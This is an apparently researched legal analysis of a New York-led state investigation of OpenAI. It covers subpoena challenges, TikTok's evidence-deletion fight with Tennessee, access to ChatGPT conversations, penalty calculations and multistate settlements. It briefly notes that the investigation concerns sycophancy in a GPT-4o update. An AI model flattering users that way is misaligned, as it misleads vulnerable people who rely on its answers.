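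The subjects reported in June would easily pass this test. James has clear authority over deceptive practices, and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update gives her a factual basis for questions about sycophancy. OpenAI would do better to argue that particular requests are too burdensome. But courts often ask whether a demand would seriously disrupt the business, and they seldom count a large legal bill alone as serious disruption. They may also have little sympathy for this argument because OpenAI sells software that can read documents quickly.

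#### Why narrowing works better

Airbnb's 2014 dispute with New York shows that a successful challenge can narrow a subpoena without ending the investigation. Eric Schneiderman, then the attorney general, demanded data on the company's hosts across the state while investigating illegal hotels and unpaid taxes. A judge in Albany agreed that Schneiderman had a basis for the inquiry but quashed the subpoena as too broad, because it covered hosts whom the relevant laws didn't affect. Schneiderman issued a narrower subpoena the next day. A week later, Airbnb agreed to provide data without names or addresses, and the state could ask for the identities of hosts it wanted to investigate further.

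Airbnb still handed over the data after winning in court, but on much better terms. A judge who finds a subpoena too broad rarely has a reason to end the investigation, and the attorney general can write another subpoena. OpenAI might persuade a judge that a request for every document about deep learning goes too far, but New York could soon replace it with a request about named models and dates.

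A motion would also attract publicity. The subpoena is still secret, but either side would probably have to file it or describe it in detail to argue over it in court. OpenAI was planning a stock-market listing, which gave it a strong reason to settle disagreements in private.

### What a court can do about disobedience

If OpenAI refuses to comply after a judge orders it to, the judge can hold the company in contempt and fine it until it obeys. The judge can also jail individual witnesses who refuse to answer, although judges rarely do this in a consumer investigation.

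James has used this power before, in the investigation that led to her civil fraud case against Donald Trump. Her office subpoenaed Trump's business documents in December 2021, and a judge ordered him to comply the following February. Trump's lawyers said he had nothing more to produce, but they didn't adequately explain how they had searched. In April 2022, the judge held Trump in contempt and fined him $10,000 a day. He paid $110,000, and an appeals court later upheld the penalty.

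A fine of that size would hardly affect OpenAI, though a judge could set a larger one. The company would probably worry more about the damage a contempt finding would do to its reputation, and about how a later court might treat missing evidence. If a company deliberately destroys evidence, a judge can let a jury assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. A judge can also order the company to pay the state's legal costs and, in some circumstances, to hand over material that would normally be privileged.

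### How Tennessee pursued TikTok's internal messages

A long dispute with TikTok shows how these powers work in a multistate investigation. Colorado and Tennessee led an inquiry into whether the app had harmed young people's mental health, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Attorney General Kaul Joins 46 State Coalition Requesting Order for TikTok*. On 2 March 2022, Tennessee served TikTok with a request for information, the state's version of an investigative subpoena. It contained 29 requests, covered the period since January 2018, and gave TikTok three weeks to answer.

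Tennessee was collecting documents for other states as well as itself, as New York may be doing now. TikTok had agreed to let Tennessee share them, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which Colorado and 21 other states later filed in the case.

#### The first motion

TikTok's employees did most of their work on Lark, a chat platform built by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Lark's "recall" feature let them permanently erase messages they had sent, and its "secure chat" feature automatically deleted messages within seven days. TikTok left both features available for about a year after it received the request, even to people under its own legal hold.

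TikTok's lawyers told the state about secure chat in February 2023. A month later, in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Motion for an Order Compelling TikTok, Inc. to Comply*, the state asked a Nashville court to make TikTok disable the deletion features, recover what it could, and send a representative to testify about what it had lost. The state also complained that TikTok had produced messages in a format that made them nearly incomprehensible. Forty-six other attorneys general supported the motion.

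The two sides reached an agreement within six weeks, and the judge made it a court order on 17 April. TikTok denied that it had failed to comply reasonably, but it accepted these terms:

- weekly meetings with the state about its progress
- no more secure chat for employees under the legal hold
- a legal hold covering more than 100 additional people, up from 95
- an outside specialist to make the chat records readable
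- a witness to testify under oath within 45 days
- payment of the state's legal fees if it had to return to court and won

#### The second and third motions

The witness appeared on 1 June 2023 but couldn't answer many of the state's questions. When asked how many messages employees had recalled since the request, he replied, "I do not know", according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Motion to Compel TikTok's Compliance with Agreed Order*. He did confirm that in December 2022, TikTok had deleted files showing who took part in group secure chats. Those files could have helped the state estimate how much evidence it had lost.

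TikTok refused to send another witness, so Tennessee filed this second motion in September. Jonathan Skrmetti, the state's attorney general, called a second motion "pretty unusual" in an interview for *TikTok faces 'significant consequences' for failure to cooperate with US states* (Swift, 2023). The judge took nearly five months to rule, then ordered TikTok to provide more witnesses. Two testified in April 2024 that the company couldn't readily determine how many messages its staff had recalled and had no way to count the secure chats.

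On 8 October 2024, the Tennessee Attorney General filed a third motion, the *Motion Requesting Remedies to Address Spoliation and Compel Compliance with Agreed Order*. The state asked for executives' text messages and records of interviews that TikTok's lawyers had conducted with 35 employees about the deletions. TikTok said the interviews were privileged. Tennessee argued that the company had lost that protection by destroying evidence, and that the interviews were the only remaining way to learn what had been deleted.

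The state also wanted a $1,000 penalty, the maximum under its statute. The money was trivial, but the penalty required a finding that TikTok had destroyed evidence to obstruct the investigation. The Colorado Department of Law pointed out that states could use such a finding in later lawsuits to argue that the missing chats were unfavorable to TikTok. Skrmetti had told Swift that a jury instruction to that effect would be the company's "worst-case scenario".

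Tennessee had no direct evidence of that intent and relied on the circumstances, especially that TikTok began automatically deleting group-chat files nine months after receiving the request. TikTok could reply that a badly managed legal hold isn't the same as a plan to obstruct. The Nashville Chancery Clerk and Master's *Trial Dockets* (2025) lists the hearing for 31 January 2025, almost three years after Tennessee served the request, but doesn't record a result.

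#### What the states gained

Tennessee's motions got the state three witnesses and readable records, and led TikTok to stop using secure chat among the relevant staff. No court order could restore the deleted messages, however. In a related dispute, a North Carolina court ordered TikTok to hand over tens of thousands of recorded Zoom meetings, which it had failed to disclose for nearly a year and a half, according to Public Radio East's *Judge tells TikTok to hand over recorded internal Zoom meetings* (2023).

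Other states didn't wait for Tennessee to finish. Fourteen attorneys general, including those of New York and California, sued TikTok on the day of the third motion. OpenAI therefore can't assume that a slow fight over documents would prevent a lawsuit, since some states may decide they already have enough evidence.

If New York had to enforce its own subpoena, other members of the June group might file a brief in support, as the states did in Tennessee. The signatures might finally suggest which states belong to the group, though not for certain. The states that backed the third motion added a footnote saying that signing didn't confirm a state was part of the TikTok investigation.

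### Can the states demand users' conversations?

TikTok also blacked out users' posts and comments in the documents it produced, citing the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986. OpenAI could make the same objection if New York demanded the content of ChatGPT conversations. No one has reported whether the June subpoena covers them, but they would be the most direct evidence of how the chatbot treats vulnerable people.

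Under the Act, companies that carry electronic messages for users or that store and process data for the public generally can't disclose the content unless the user consents or another exception applies. A government agency can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as a user's name and login times. It can also use a subpoena authorized by state law to get some stored content if it notifies the user first.

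In practice, a state would probably struggle to get conversations that way. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since then. A warrant requires probable cause connected to a crime, so it is poorly suited to a civil consumer investigation. If the Act and the reasoning in *Warshak* both cover ChatGPT, New York could probably get conversations only from users who agreed to share them.

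#### Whether the Act covers ChatGPT

The Act may not cover ChatGPT. Congress was thinking of services that carry messages between people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software. OpenAI could therefore count as the recipient, and the Act lets a recipient disclose what it receives.

OpenAI could answer that it processes data for its users, which is the other kind of service the Act protects. But that protection applies only if the company lacks permission to use the content for unrelated purposes, and OpenAI trains models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Tennessee made a similar argument against TikTok, relying on a 2024 decision in which a California appeals court held that the Act didn't protect content that Snap used for its own profit. The California Supreme Court later agreed to review that decision. OpenAI would have a stronger claim for its business customers'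 data, which it doesn't use for training by default.

Tennessee also argued that TikTok's users had consented, because the company's privacy policy said it might disclose their content in response to government inquiries. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure to meet a legal obligation, but the argument is a little circular in its case, because OpenAI has no legal obligation to disclose what the Act forbids it to disclose. A judge might also hesitate to find real consent in a policy that few people read.

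#### The New York Times case

Judges in the Times case have already made OpenAI hand over conversations. The publishers wanted 120 million chat logs to look for copies of their articles, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to run the search itself and produce only the relevant chats. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected users' privacy well enough.

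The dispute was about relevance and privacy, so it didn't settle how the Act applies to chatbots. The result is still awkward for OpenAI, because the Act has no exception for a private company's civil demand. If the Act fully protected these logs, the publishers should have had an even weaker claim to them than a state would.

New York couldn't simply copy that order, because the publishers had already sued and a judge was supervising who could see the logs. A state that hasn't sued would have to negotiate equivalent protections or ask a court to impose them. Removing names and addresses also doesn't make every chat anonymous, because people describe their families, jobs and illnesses.

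New York may not need the conversations themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company must have classified chats to produce that figure, so New York could ask for the method and the underlying statistics without seeing anyone's messages. For individual cases, users or their families could supply the transcripts.

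### Objections based on retaliation and free speech

OpenAI could also ask a federal court to block the subpoena on constitutional grounds. It couldn't invoke the right against self-incrimination, which protects people but not corporations. It has a more plausible claim under the First Amendment, which protects speech and freedom of association. Three cases show how courts have ruled on First Amendment claims like this.

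| Case | What the state demanded | What the federal court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v. Hood* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | Records about illegal content available through Google's services | Google had sued too early because Mississippi hadn't tried to enforce its subpoena |
| *Media Matters v. Paxton* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) | Records from a media watchdog that had criticized the social network X | Texas had probably retaliated against the group for its reporting, so an order blocking the demand remained in place |
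| *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026) | Donors' identities, among other records | The group could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for New Jersey to enforce it |

#### What First Choice changed

First Choice runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. The state's attorney general wanted donors' names, phone numbers and employers so officials could ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them about providing abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026). First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts held that it should raise its objections in state court.

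On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the demand for donor information had already injured First Choice's right of association, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains. The ruling weakens the reasoning in *Google v. Hood*, at least when an unenforced subpoena discourages people from exercising a constitutional right.

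The US Supreme Court (2026) ruled on who can sue and when. It didn't decide whether New Jersey's subpoena was lawful, and it sent the case back to the appeals court. First Choice received the subpoena in 2023, so winning the right to be heard took more than two years.

OpenAI would find it hard to use the decision because its customers pay for a product rather than support a cause, and none of the subjects reported in June concerns donors or members. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) expects earlier federal review of broad state demands that affect rights of association. A demand for the names of people who had discussed politics or religion with ChatGPT might qualify for such review, but the states could avoid it by asking for data without names.

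#### Whether OpenAI could prove retaliation

To rely on *Media Matters*, OpenAI would have to show that the states sent the subpoena to punish it for something it had said. Media Matters could show retaliation fairly easily because Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened his investigation soon after the group reported that advertisements on X were appearing next to extremist posts, and he publicly attacked the group as a radical organization.

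OpenAI might point to its lobbying against state regulation of AI. But attorneys general of both parties had been warning chatbot companies about harm to users since August 2025, which gives the states an obvious reason to investigate that is unrelated to lobbying. New York and Colorado have also not commented publicly on the June subpoena, so OpenAI has no hostile announcement to quote.

Even hostile statements might not be enough to prove bad faith. James had criticized Trump for years before her office investigated him, and Trump cited those remarks when he asked a federal court to stop the investigation. The judge dismissed his lawsuit in 2022, finding that he hadn't shown bad faith by the state.

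OpenAI could argue instead that questions about how it trains ChatGPT interfere with its editorial choices. This argument might help against a demand about political views in ChatGPT's answers. It seems much weaker against questions about safety tests or advertising, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims and a state needs evidence to find out whether a claim was misleading.

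#### Choosing between state and federal court

OpenAI would also have to choose its court early. Federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once a state has begun certain kinds of enforcement case, so OpenAI would be safest suing in federal court before New York filed a motion to compel. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* argues that a company that litigates in state court first will almost certainly lose its chance of federal review.

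ExxonMobil challenged a climate-related demand from Massachusetts in the state's courts and lost. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to hear its constitutional claims against the state because the company could have raised them in the earlier case. If OpenAI thinks it has a serious First Amendment claim, it can't safely count on raising it in federal court after losing a motion to quash in New York.

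## How penalties and repayments are calculated

The internal records that New York has demanded could also help the states calculate how much money to seek. State consumer laws set a maximum civil penalty for each violation, so a judge must decide how many violations a company committed and how much to impose for each. The maximum per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the number of violations could be in the millions.

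### Maximum penalties in three states

New York can ask for up to $5,000 for each violation of section 349 or 350 of the General Business Law, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). FindLaw gives the same figure as of January 2026. A higher rate applies to some violations during a declared state of emergency, but it is unlikely to matter in a case about a chatbot.

California has the lowest penalty limit, but one misleading advertisement can be penalized twice because it can violate both the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. Counsel Stack's *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter* gives a limit of $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* gives another $2,500 under the False Advertising Law.

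Colorado's limit is $20,000 per violation, according to the text that Counsel Stack publishes with amendments through August 2025. In 2019, legislators raised it from $2,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. The earlier law, printed in Justia's *Civil penalties* (2016), also capped the total for a related series of violations at $500,000. The current text has no general cap, but it caps penalties for certain charity-fundraising violations at $3 million, so legislators probably omitted a general cap on purpose.

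All three states can charge more when the victims are older.

| State | Ordinary maximum per violation | Maximum for older victims | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $5,000 | Up to $10,000 extra | People 65 or older |
| California | $2,500 under each of two laws | Up to $2,500 extra under the Unfair Competition Law | People 65 or older, and disabled people of any age |
| Colorado | $20,000 | $50,000 instead of $20,000 | People 60 or older |

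New York's extra penalty is the hardest to predict. The New York State Senate's *Additional civil penalty for consumer frauds against elderly persons* allows "an additional civil penalty not to exceed ten thousand dollars", but omits the words "for each violation", which appear in the ordinary penalty section. OpenAI could argue that this caps the extra penalty at $10,000 for an entire case. The state would answer that legislators can't have meant to cap it so low for a fraud on thousands of retired people.

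Judges in New York and California must also consider whether the company knew it was targeting older people and how badly it hurt them. In California, it is enough that the company should have known, according to FindLaw. Colorado's penalty section has no such test.

### Penalties, restitution and surrendered profits

A company pays civil penalties to the state as punishment, and restitution to consumers to return what they paid or lost. A court may also order disgorgement, which makes the company surrender the profits it earned by breaking the law, even if nobody can trace the money to particular customers.

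These remedies can produce very different sums for the same conduct. Suppose a misleading claim persuaded 10,000 people in one state to buy a month of ChatGPT for $20. Full refunds would cost OpenAI $200,000. Users of the free version would get no refund because they paid nothing, but the state could still seek penalties for misleading them. To order disgorgement, a judge would have to calculate OpenAI's profit from the 10,000 sales, and the company might argue that its computing costs left no profit.

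New York's section 63(12) lets a court order restitution and damages, and the state's courts have also allowed disgorgement under it. The section sets no penalty per violation, but the attorney general can seek penalties by adding claims under sections 349 and 350 to the same lawsuit. California's attorney general has been able to seek disgorgement in unfair-competition and false-advertising cases since 2024.

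Private plaintiffs who sue under the same two California laws can get restitution and court orders, but not civil penalties, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws*. A state's penalty claim is therefore a greater risk to OpenAI than a customer's suit under those laws, especially where each customer lost little.

### One advertisement counted three ways

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI runs a misleading advertisement 100 times in a state. One million residents see it, and 10,000 of them sign up for ChatGPT. The table gives the maximum penalty in each state if a court counts each run, each sign-up or each viewer as a violation.

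| State and rate | 100 runs | 10,000 sign-ups | 1 million viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, $2,500 | $250,000 | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| New York, $5,000 | $500,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Colorado, $20,000 | $2 million | $200 million | $20 billion |

These figures are maximums, and a judge can impose far less. A penalty of $1 per viewer, for example, would total $1 million in any of the three states. The California figures assume that the state uses only one of its two laws, and using both would double them.

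Colorado's rate is eight times California's, but counting viewers instead of runs multiplies the penalty by 10,000. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore focus much more on the counting method than on the rate.

If 100,000 of the million viewers qualified as older victims, the maximum penalty counted per viewer would rise to $2.75 billion in California and $23 billion in Colorado. New York's maximum would rise by either $10,000 or $1 billion, depending on how a court interpreted the extra penalty.

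Colorado's statute treats a violation as separate "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved", so a court there would have little reason to count how many times an advertisement ran. It would still have to decide whether someone who saw the advertisement and ignored it was "involved". New York's penalty section contains no rule for counting violations.

In a multistate case, each state would do this calculation separately for its own residents.

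### How California courts have counted

In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a real estate agent had placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers eight times, and prosecutors wanted to count violations by circulation. A California appeals court rejected this method because the Los Angeles Times's circulation alone could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute, which would have violated the agent's right to due process.

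The same court rejected the trial judge's rule that one edition could never produce more than one violation. It set a minimum of one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded by buying or inquiring. A state could still prove a million violations, but only by showing that a million people had read the advertisement.

Later courts required less proof from states. In 1993, one court approved a penalty for every misleading letter a lawyer had mailed to homeowners, whether or not they read it. In 2013, another let the state count a percentage of the audience for a tax-preparation company's advertisements when calculating penalties, using Nielsen ratings for the television ads.

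#### The Johnson & Johnson case

California relied on those decisions in its case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon, which sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The state accused them of hiding the mesh's risks from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted every misleading instruction leaflet and marketing communication as a violation. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalty came to $343,993,750.

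Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead, or to base the number on how many women needed another operation. The appeals court upheld the judge's method. Its full opinion, in an appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2022), distinguishes Ethicon's communications from the advertisement in *Olson* because Ethicon aimed them at doctors and likely patients, including by using people's search histories to choose who saw its online advertisements.

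The appeals court removed nearly $42 million for sales talks and other spoken marketing because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's representatives had said, leaving $302,037,500. The judgment became final in February 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

Ethicon also objected that the state's accountant had counted brochures that sales staff ordered, some of which they may never have handed out. The appeals court agreed that a more careful estimate would have been better, but Ethicon had admitted that it couldn't say how many brochures it had distributed. A company without good records may have to accept the state's estimate.

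#### Counting messages and chatbot answers

A television commercial for ChatGPT would resemble the advertisement in *Olson*, because OpenAI would be addressing the general public. An email to selected subscribers would be more like the lawyer's letters, and a court might well count each email as a separate violation.

ChatGPT's answers are even more individual, because it writes each one for a particular user. If a state persuaded a judge to treat misleading answers as violations, it could ask for a penalty for each one. The ruling on Ethicon's sales talks would then be a serious obstacle, because the state would need evidence of what ChatGPT had written, and users' conversations may be the hardest records to get.

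A representative sample of conversations might solve this problem. Courts have accepted estimates of how many people received a known message, but estimating how many unseen messages were misleading goes further.

### How judges choose an amount

California judges must impose some penalty for every violation, but they have wide discretion over the amount. The law tells them to consider any of these factors that the parties raise, along with anything else relevant:

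- how serious the misconduct was
- how many violations there were
- whether the company persisted, and for how long
- whether it acted willfully
- its assets, liabilities and net worth

Nearly all of them counted against Johnson & Johnson. The trial judge called the misconduct grave because the mesh could cause permanent pain, and found that Ethicon had knowingly misled people for 17 years. The company pointed out that it had reviewed its warnings internally before using them. The appeals court thought this made the misconduct worse, since it suggested that the misstatements were deliberate. The final penalty was less than 0.5% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth, which was more than $70 billion.

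In a case about the GPT-4o update, the short duration would count in OpenAI's favor because it withdrew the update quickly. The testers' doubts could be used as evidence of willfulness, though they were much vaguer than what Ethicon knew about its mesh. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford a large penalty while preparing a stock-market listing, but it could cite its debts and losses, because the California factors refer to net worth and liabilities, not market value.

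The ordinary penalty sections in New York and Colorado don't list factors for judges to weigh, so the statutes give them less guidance. Lawyers on both sides would probably still argue about much the same factors.

### Constitutional limits and the Trump case

The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans excessive fines. California courts decide whether a penalty is excessive by considering the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the company's ability to pay. The third factor favored Johnson & Johnson, because a federal law capped comparable penalties for medical devices at $1 million. The appeals court decided that the other three factors outweighed it.

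Ethicon also argued that it had no fair warning of such a large penalty. The court noted that the statutes gave the rate and that Ethicon had signed a tolling agreement in October 2012, during the state's investigation. From then on, Ethicon knew the risk and could have changed its communications. The June 2026 subpoena could similarly weaken a fair-warning argument by OpenAI if OpenAI continues a practice that the subpoena asks about.

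New York's civil fraud case against Donald Trump shows how a much larger award can fail. Letitia James sued under section 63(12), alleging that Trump and his companies had exaggerated the value of their assets to lenders and insurers. In 2024 the trial judge ordered the defendants to pay $464.6 million, including interest. The judge based this disgorgement on the defendants' savings on loan interest and their profits from property deals.

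On 21 August 2025, a five-judge appeals court threw out the whole amount (JURIST, *New York appeals court rejects $465M award in Trump civil fraud case*, 2025). By then, further interest had raised it above $527 million, according to Fortune (2025). The judges left in place the trial judge's other punishments, including limits on how the defendants could do business in New York.

All five judges agreed to cancel the payment, but they disagreed about the rest of the case. Two judges, Dianne Renwick and Peter Moulton, would have upheld the fraud finding but thought the payment was an excessive fine. The ABA Journal's *Compromise decision in Trump civil case tosses nearly $500M disgorgement order* describes a 2-2-1 split and a compromise that allowed the case to go to a higher court. The ruling is therefore weaker support for OpenAI than the unanimous result suggests.

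The Eighth Amendment matters because a payment that a court labels disgorgement may really be a punishment. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, gives two reasons to doubt that label in the Trump case: the lenders had lost no money, and the order made defendants liable for gains they hadn't personally received. New York would have a stronger claim to OpenAI's subscription income, because customers paid the company directly. It would have more trouble claiming profits connected with free users, who, like Trump's lenders, had no obvious financial loss.

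In September 2025, James asked the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, to restore the award, according to CBS News' *New York attorney general appeals ruling that erased Trump's massive penalty*. Trump also appealed, and both appeals were before the court in February 2026, according to its *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026).

In April, Trump asked the court to overturn the fraud finding as well. His lawyers argued that Michael Cohen, his former lawyer and a witness for the state, had since cast doubt on his own testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Appeals Civil Fraud Ruling, Cites His Ex-Lawyer Cohen* (2026). The trial court later ordered the state to preserve notes of its meetings with Cohen, as Law360's *NY AG Must Preserve Cohen Docs In Trump's Civil Fraud Case* reports.

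The Court of Appeals had not ruled by early December. If it restores the award, New York will be able to threaten OpenAI with a much larger claim for profits under section 63(12). If it agrees with Renwick and Moulton, the state will have more reason to rely on refunds and the $5,000 penalty.

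## How a multistate investigation ends in a settlement

States and companies usually settle before a judge calculates any penalty. The states get money and changes in conduct without the risk of losing at trial, and the company replaces an unknown cost with a known one. But an investigation can also end with nothing for the states to enforce.

### Closings, assurances and judgments

An attorney general can stop investigating without anyone having to sign anything, and an office that never announced its investigation has little reason to announce the end of it. The company may get a short letter, or it may stop hearing from the state. The office can reopen the matter later if the deadline for suing hasn't passed. If New York had dropped the June investigation in the autumn, the public record in early December might have looked the same.

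A company can also change its product and hope that the states lose interest. By May 2026, some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Voluntary changes give a company little protection, as OpenAI's experience in California shows. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions and by a talk with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over different problems.

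The state needs a signed agreement to enforce a company's promise. In an assurance of discontinuance, the company agrees to stop a practice, often paying money as well, and the state doesn't sue. Section 63(15) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general accept an assurance without a judge's approval. If the company breaks it, the state still has to go to court, but evidence of the breach counts as "prima facie proof" that the company violated the underlying law, which the company then has to rebut. Other states call the document an assurance of voluntary compliance, and some require the attorney general to file it with a court.

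A consent judgment requires a lawsuit, but the two sides can agree on the terms before the suit is filed. When Arkansas settled with the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2022, it filed its complaint along with a judgment the two sides had already negotiated, according to the Circuit Court of Faulkner County, Arkansas' *Consent Judgment* (2022). The judge who signs a consent judgment doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. In federal court in California, the judge decides whether the agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. That test appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), in which 29 states and Meta asked the court to approve a settlement over Facebook and Instagram.

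Once a judge signs the settlement, a company that breaks its terms is disobeying a court order, and the judge can hold it in contempt. California can also seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under its Unfair Competition Law, more than twice the ordinary maximum. The company usually gets a chance to respond first. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Final Consent Judgment* (2022) against Juul requires the state to describe the suspected breach and give the company 30 days to answer, unless a threat to health or safety calls for immediate action.

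| Ending | Who signs | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet closing | Nobody | Nobody | The state can reopen the investigation |
| Voluntary changes | Nobody | Nobody | The state can investigate or sue, and a broken public promise may itself be deceptive |
| Assurance of discontinuance | The company and the attorney general | That attorney general | A lawsuit, in which New York can use the breach as proof of a violation |
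| Consent judgment | The company, the attorney general and a judge | That attorney general, through the court | Contempt, and in some states extra penalties |

### Why one deal produces many judgments

In the first Juul settlement, the states negotiated a model judgment. Most then used their own versions of it, though a few signed assurances instead. New Jersey filed in Mercer County under New Jersey law. A Kansas judge signed that state's version the same day, according to the Shawnee County District Court's *Journal Entry of Consent Judgment* (2022). Each document settled only one state's claims, so the courts of that state were the natural place to enforce it.

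New Jersey's judgment provides that "a State may not enforce the Consent Judgment of another State". If OpenAI signed similar judgments and then broke its promises to users everywhere, New York could act only on its own judgment. A small state with few lawyers might never enforce its judgment. Users couldn't enforce the judgments either, because New Jersey's version gives rights only to the state and the parties it released.

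The Meta settlement is a partial exception. The 29 states could seek a single judgment from one federal court because they had sued Meta together there in 2023, partly under the federal children's online privacy law. A group that settles before suing would normally use state courts.

### How the states divide the money

The company normally agrees to a total and lets the states split it. The first group of states to settle with Juul could divide the money "in their sole discretion" and only had to tell the company the result. The second group agreed that if a listed state stayed out, Juul's total payment would fall in proportion to that state's population, so Juul would pay only for the states that gave up their claims.

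Population doesn't fully explain how much each state receives. In a 2022 settlement with Google, Tennessee received $14.6 million (Tennessee Attorney General, *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking*, 2022). Georgia has about 50% more people but received $12.4 million (Georgia Attorney General, *Carr*, 2022). In the first Juul settlement, Georgia expected more than $19 million (Georgia Attorney General, *Carr and AG Colleagues Reach $438.5 Million Agreement with JUUL Labs*, 2022). Connecticut, which helped lead that case, expected at least $16.2 million with only a third of Georgia's population. The most likely explanation is that the states that do the work get extra money, but the states may also have considered the strength of each state's laws or its costs.

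Much of the money goes to public programs and the attorneys general's offices. New Jersey set aside 15% of each Juul payment for its health department, mainly for programs to help young people quit or avoid vaping, and let the attorney general use the rest for things like legal costs and future cases. A similar settlement with OpenAI probably wouldn't pay ChatGPT users who were harmed.

### What the company gets from a release

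In return for paying, the company wants a release, which is the state's promise not to sue over past conduct. New Jersey gave up its civil claims, including any it did not yet know about, over how Juul had designed, marketed and sold its products. The release also protected Juul's officers, employees and most of its shareholders. Juul denied wrongdoing, and the state agreed that nobody could use the judgment as evidence of it in other cases.

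The company may also get a tax benefit. Federal tax law generally doesn't let a company deduct a fine, but it can allow a deduction for restitution. In the judgment against Juul (State of California, 2023), the settling states agreed to report at least half of the settlement money as restitution and remediation.

New Jersey kept the right to bring criminal, securities, tax, antitrust and environmental cases. People who said Juul had addicted them could also still sue. After the first settlement, the company still faced hundreds of personal lawsuits and nine from other states, according to KFF Health News' *Juul Will Pay $439 Million To Settle Teen Marketing Case*.

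OpenAI's lawyers would probably ask for a release of all claims connected with ChatGPT. New York has reason to offer less, because a release that broad might cover problems the states haven't investigated, including parts of the July 2026 incident. A release normally covers only conduct up to the date of the judgment, so it wouldn't protect OpenAI from claims about a model it launched a month later.

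### Google and Juul compared

*Google settles charges of user location-tracking for $391.5 million* (Collins, 2022) reports that the Google case began after a 2018 Associated Press story. The states alleged that Google kept recording users' movements after those users thought they had turned tracking off. The Juul investigation concerned e-cigarette marketing to teenagers and misleading claims about nicotine.

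| | Google | Juul, first group | Juul, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2022 | Agreed in principle September 2022; judgments that December | April 2023 |
| Members | 40 states | 32 states and Puerto Rico | Six states and the District of Columbia |
| Lead states | Oregon and Nebraska | Connecticut, Texas and Oregon | New York and California |
| Time taken | Four years | About two years | About three and a half years from New York's lawsuit |
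| Money | $391.5 million | $435.0 million in six annual payments, or more if Juul spread them over eight or ten | $462 million in eight payments |
| Main conduct terms | Clearer notices about location tracking | Limits on marketing and sales; checks on shops | Similar limits, longer checks on shops and a public archive of documents |

Google agreed to show users more information when they changed a location setting, make the key facts about tracking unavoidable, and publish a web page about the data it collected, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2022). These terms didn't stop the tracking, and they came late. Google told the press that it had dropped the disputed practices years earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay $391 Million Over ‘Crafty’ Location Tracking* (2022) reported.

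Most of the first Juul settlement's limits also covered practices the company had already abandoned, according to FOX 9's *Juul to pay nearly $440 million in states' teen vaping settlement*. Such terms still have some value, because a company can reverse a voluntary change at any time but needs permission to be released from a judgment. OpenAI could likewise agree to keep its existing parental controls and age-estimating software. The states could then stop OpenAI from removing them, but users wouldn't notice any immediate difference.

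#### What the second Juul group gained by waiting

The investigation of Juul opened in 2020 with 39 states, according to NACS's *Juul Ordered to Pay $438.5 Million to 34 States and Territories* (2022). The membership kept changing even after the deal. Maine was on the list of states when Connecticut announced the agreement in September 2022 but not in the final judgments, while Missouri appeared only in the judgments.

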